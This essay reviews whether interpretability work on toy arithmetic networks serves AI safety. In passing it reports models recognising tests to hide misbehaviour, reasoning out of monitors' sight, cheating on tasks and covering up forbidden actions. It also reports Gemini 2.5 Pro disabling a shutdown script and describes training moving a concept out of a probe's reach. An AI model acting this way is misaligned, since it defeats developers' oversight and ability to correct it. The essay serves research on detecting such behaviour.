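Small models can also make a method look worse than it is. In 2023, Anthropic rated how well people could interpret individual neurons in a one-layer language model, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata estimates that most neurons in a modern language model have one main job. The two studies used different measures, but if he is right, the poor results on a small model helped turn researchers away from a workable approach.

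However, neither of these language models had a known algorithm to check against, so the researchers judged features and neurons by whether they seemed to make sense, which is a much weaker test. A defender of modular addition can therefore accept both examples and argue that the task is valuable because its answer is known, not because the model is small. If a method misses the five key frequencies, it has a definite fault or needs a different basis. Finding them only justifies trying the method on something harder.

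Researchers can also test methods against known answers in larger models. In one experiment that Google DeepMind cites, researchers fine-tuned a language model to have a hidden goal and asked colleagues who did not know the goal to find it. This test is closer to what safety teams need, but a small fraction of the documents in the colleagues' dataset were obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to a clever search. The experimenters also knew only the goal, not the mechanism by which the model pursued it. Small algorithmic networks are still among the few places where researchers can check whether a method has recovered the right mechanism.

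### Early warning

Some dangerous abilities might appear abruptly. If abrupt improvements have gradual internal causes that researchers can measure, developers could get a warning before the ability shows up in tests. Modular addition provides good evidence that the causes are gradual, because the restricted and excluded losses moved while test accuracy stayed low.

It is hard to measure the causes in time. Nanda and colleagues derived their measures from the finished circuit, and the more general measures that others have proposed give false alarms or little warning.

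Nanda also has doubts about the first premise. Grokking occurs only under particular settings, and he thinks it is only a hint that individual circuits may form suddenly. Confirming this would take much more evidence from real models. Something like "true reasoning" probably consists of many circuits, each with its own transition. If those transitions happen at different points in training, the overall ability may improve smoothly, with no single moment to warn about.

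One reply is that researchers could take apart a model that already has a dangerous ability, find out what formed before that ability, and watch for the same precursor while training the next model. Howe's forecasts worked best on small language models, for an ability whose precursor was already known. The plan assumes that the next model will acquire the ability in the same way, which is doubtful. Even the key frequencies change from one seed to the next, and removing the attention heads that Tran's measure picked out hurt one model and helped a larger one.

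This argument has little support so far by the second criterion, because no developer has reported relying on such a warning. The aim is still current, though. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic needs interpretability for, among other things, anticipating how training will shape a model's alignment.

### Assurance against hidden behaviour

The most ambitious argument concerns models that might deceive their developers:

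1. A model could behave well whenever anyone tests it and badly at other times.
2. Tests of behaviour cannot rule this out.
3. A complete account of the model's computation could.
4. Researchers must learn to give complete accounts on networks small enough to allow it.

Leo Gao (2025) makes a version of this argument in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity. He compares behavioural tests to finding a software bug by printing out a few values at a time. Each test yields a little information, and the picture may be misleading. Understanding the mechanism is more like using a debugger, which lets the programmer see what the program is doing. He thinks this understanding matters most when behaviour cannot separate two hypotheses, as when a model may be scheming.

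The first two premises look stronger than they did when Nanda and colleagues published. The tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed misbehaviour because the model recognised them as tests. Developers can also read a model's written reasoning, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

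Most of the problems are with the third premise. The part of the network that the account leaves out may contain a harmful exception. Google DeepMind's team thinks of a network as having some legible structure, which drives its main behaviour, and a long tail of increasingly messy rules that also affect performance. Interpretability has succeeded mostly with the legible structure, but assurance requires understanding the messy rules. The team also points to self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when a researcher removes one, making the ablation result misleading.

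A commenter on Gao's essay argues that completeness is out of reach even for a single question about a model, because being certain of the answer would require accounting for the whole network to show that no other structure changes it. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a discussion between researchers, opens with a sceptic who has a similar doubt. The sceptic argues that existing explanations account for too little of a model's performance to be close to complete, but admits that it is hard to be confident a new field will fail.

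The fourth premise also has a weakness. Complete accounts of small networks are useful practice only if the method carries over to larger ones, and ARC's method already had problems between 32 and 432 parameters.

One can reply that assurance comes in degrees. Nanda, who now leads Google DeepMind's team, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that safety needs a portfolio of methods, each adding some confidence. He has become "a big convert to probes", which are simple tools that he says work. They check whether a model's activity points in a direction associated with a concept such as deception.

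Partial tools may stop working when developers rely on them, though. Suppose a probe detects when a model represents cats, and developers penalise the model during training whenever the probe responds. If representing cats still helps with the task, training can move the concept to another direction that the probe doesn't detect. *The Story So Far* uses this example, and the same could happen with deception. A second commenter on Gao's essay considers this risk the main reason to pursue deeper understanding, which might be harder to evade and would help developers correct a problem at its source.

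This is a good reason to want complete understanding, but it is much weaker evidence that studying tiny networks will lead to it, because nobody has yet extended a complete account of a toy network, step by step, to a useful one.

### Effects on capabilities

Knowledge of how networks learn could also help developers build more powerful ones. Some research on grokking is openly about faster learning. Prieto and colleagues, for instance, changed the gradient to remove the delay before generalization. The benefit for language models is probably small, because ordinary pre-training rarely has a long delay to remove.

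Nanda acknowledges the concern about interpretability in general, but guesses that good work in the field does much more good than harm. A commenter on Google DeepMind's essay is less comfortable with curiosity-driven research, because curiosity also drove much of the AI progress that created the risk.

Research on tiny arithmetic networks seems to have limited direct benefit for safety and limited danger of advancing capabilities, because techniques too specific to help a safety team with a large model are unlikely to help anyone make that model more capable. Capabilities work has also helped interpretability. Cammarata reports that design changes meant to help deep layers learn had the side effect of making their neurons easier to interpret.

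### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

A Google DeepMind team announced in an essay published on 1 December 2025 that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. Nanda and Bilal Chughtai, who co-wrote the essay, had both reverse-engineered small arithmetic networks. The team was disappointed with the progress towards that goal, in its own work and in others'. Meanwhile, models had begun to show behaviour worth investigating, such as recognising tests and cheating on tasks.

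They now recommend starting with the simplest method that might work, even if it doesn't involve looking inside the model. In one study, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving math problems and sometimes disabled a shutdown script after being told that it would be shut down once it asked for the next problem. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. They had planned to try more elaborate methods only if this one failed.

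For exploratory work, they advise researchers to choose a setting that resembles future systems in important ways, then stop after about two weeks and look for a task that would confirm their findings. They leave toy models and GPT-2 Small off their list of such settings because it is too easy to end up studying quirks that don't generalise.

A commenter objected that this kind of planning steers people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, let alone before they had them. The team concedes that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to continue with it, but expects researchers to do too much of it anyway because they enjoy it. The team says it is hard to tell whether too many people work on full reverse-engineering. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online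 review of AI safety research, estimates that the approach occupies the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers.

Gao's essay appeared four days later. Besides the debugger argument, Gao argues that advanced AI will probably look very different from current models, and that a safety method is more likely to keep working if its developers know why it works. He also disputes that the ambitious approach lacks good feedback. Researchers can replace a model's activity with what their explanations predict, or ablate everything outside a proposed circuit, and see how much performance drops. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest such measures, so there is plenty of room to measure progress.

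His example of progress is the size of circuits in language models. In 2022, researchers explained how GPT-2 Small picks the right name to complete a sentence, using a circuit of over two dozen attention heads. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had more than 1,500, and the explanation did not cover the MLPs. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The comparison somewhat favours the newer work, as Gao acknowledges, because his team trained new models to have few connections instead of explaining an existing one.

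Gao does not expect this technique to scale to the largest models. He sees small models as steps toward larger ones, and thinks a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, would teach researchers how to make an interpretable GPT-2. By this reasoning, work on small models is useful only if each step makes the next one easier. Work on modular addition meets that condition only in part. It led to better explanations of other arithmetic networks, but Nanda found its techniques of little use on real models.

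In January 2026, ARC made a different criticism of the ambitious researchers, arguing that they had put too much effort into "partially understanding incredibly complex models" and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. ARC reasons that understanding a model with a few hundred parameters should become easy before anyone can understand a language model with billions. Since language models can do the same tasks as ARC's tiny networks, it regards fully understanding those networks as practically a prerequisite for understanding language models.

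The reasoning is persuasive for anyone who wants full understanding, but a pragmatist can accept it and conclude that a goal with such a distant first milestone is a poor bet. ARC is closer to the pragmatists on measurement, because it tests its methods against random sampling and expects partial success to help estimate the probability of rare failures.

Much of the dispute is about time. Google DeepMind's team wants results within about ten years and gives extra weight to the possibility of human-level AI within two to five. A programme that still struggles to explain a model with 432 parameters is unlikely to finish that soon by human effort alone. Defenders of the ambitious approach answer that AI may do much of the work, and that researchers should prepare good questions and measures for it now. This has become more plausible as AI systems have taken on more research. But those systems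 would still need a clear standard for what counts as an explanation, and small models are a reasonable place to develop one.

### Whether large networks are already legible

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire gave a different reason to move on from tiny models. He argues that people can already read large networks.

Most of the field had come to doubt this because of polysemantic neurons, which seem to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous one, in an image classifier, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons. If that is right, studying neurons one at a time will not work, and researchers first need something like a sparse autoencoder to separate the concepts.

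Cammarata helped find the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. In that circuit, information about cars seemed to spread into a group of neurons for dogs. He now thinks he and Chris Olah misread it. They had assumed that later neurons recovered the car information, but he reports that none do. He also retrained the image classifier, InceptionV1, with modern improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data. In the new version, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

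His evidence for language models is more tentative. In the model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The poles appear to be a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately. These figures come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job. He argues that much of the remaining mixture comes from neurons that branch out as they learn. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

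The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that Altman took a particular interest in this work while OpenAI was discussing whether to acquire or partner with Goodfire. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supports this work with tests of how well short descriptions of neurons predict when those neurons will be active. Cammarata is a co-author, so this support is not independent.

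In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), both at Anthropic, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the Bible. In both cases it promotes the word "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

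Some researchers do not accept the new view. In August 2026, Turner and colleagues still treated polysemantic neurons as one of the two main obstacles to reading weights.

If Cammarata is right, the existence proof from modular addition has been followed by one in a much larger model, and there is less reason to practise on toy models first. But describing neurons is only part of explaining a computation. In Nanda and colleagues' network, simple formulas described most of the neurons but did not explain how the ReLU multiplied waves. Descriptions of 90% of a language model's neurons could leave a similar gap, and they would not rule out harmful behaviour that depends on the other 10%.

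*Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that the gap is also conceptual. Researchers describe circuits as competing during training without a clear account of what a circuit is or where one ends and another begins. In modular addition, the frequencies provide natural boundaries, so the question hardly arises. Such a clean example can make the general problem look solved.

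### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had also shifted away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding networks. The team now gives more weight to work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

Lindsey's reasons are mostly practical. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers need monitors that read internal activity. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" during these incidents, which its behaviour alone may not reveal.

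This work has moved far from modular addition. For one new tool, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe the model's internal activity in words, and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have contained much of the information in the activity. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model took a situation for a test without saying so.

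This passes the first two criteria easily. Unlike the Fourier addition circuit, which explains how a model computes its answer, it translates what a model represents without showing the computation. The translator is a large network that nobody fully understands. Training rewards it for accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, although in tests the descriptions became more informative as training went on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods, including other interpretability techniques.

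According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools of this kind, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Making them reliable requires ways to tell accurate readings from merely plausible ones. Small networks with known mechanisms can help test some of the techniques used to check these readings. But a network that only does addition contains nothing to translate into words, so the translation tools themselves need to be tested on language models.
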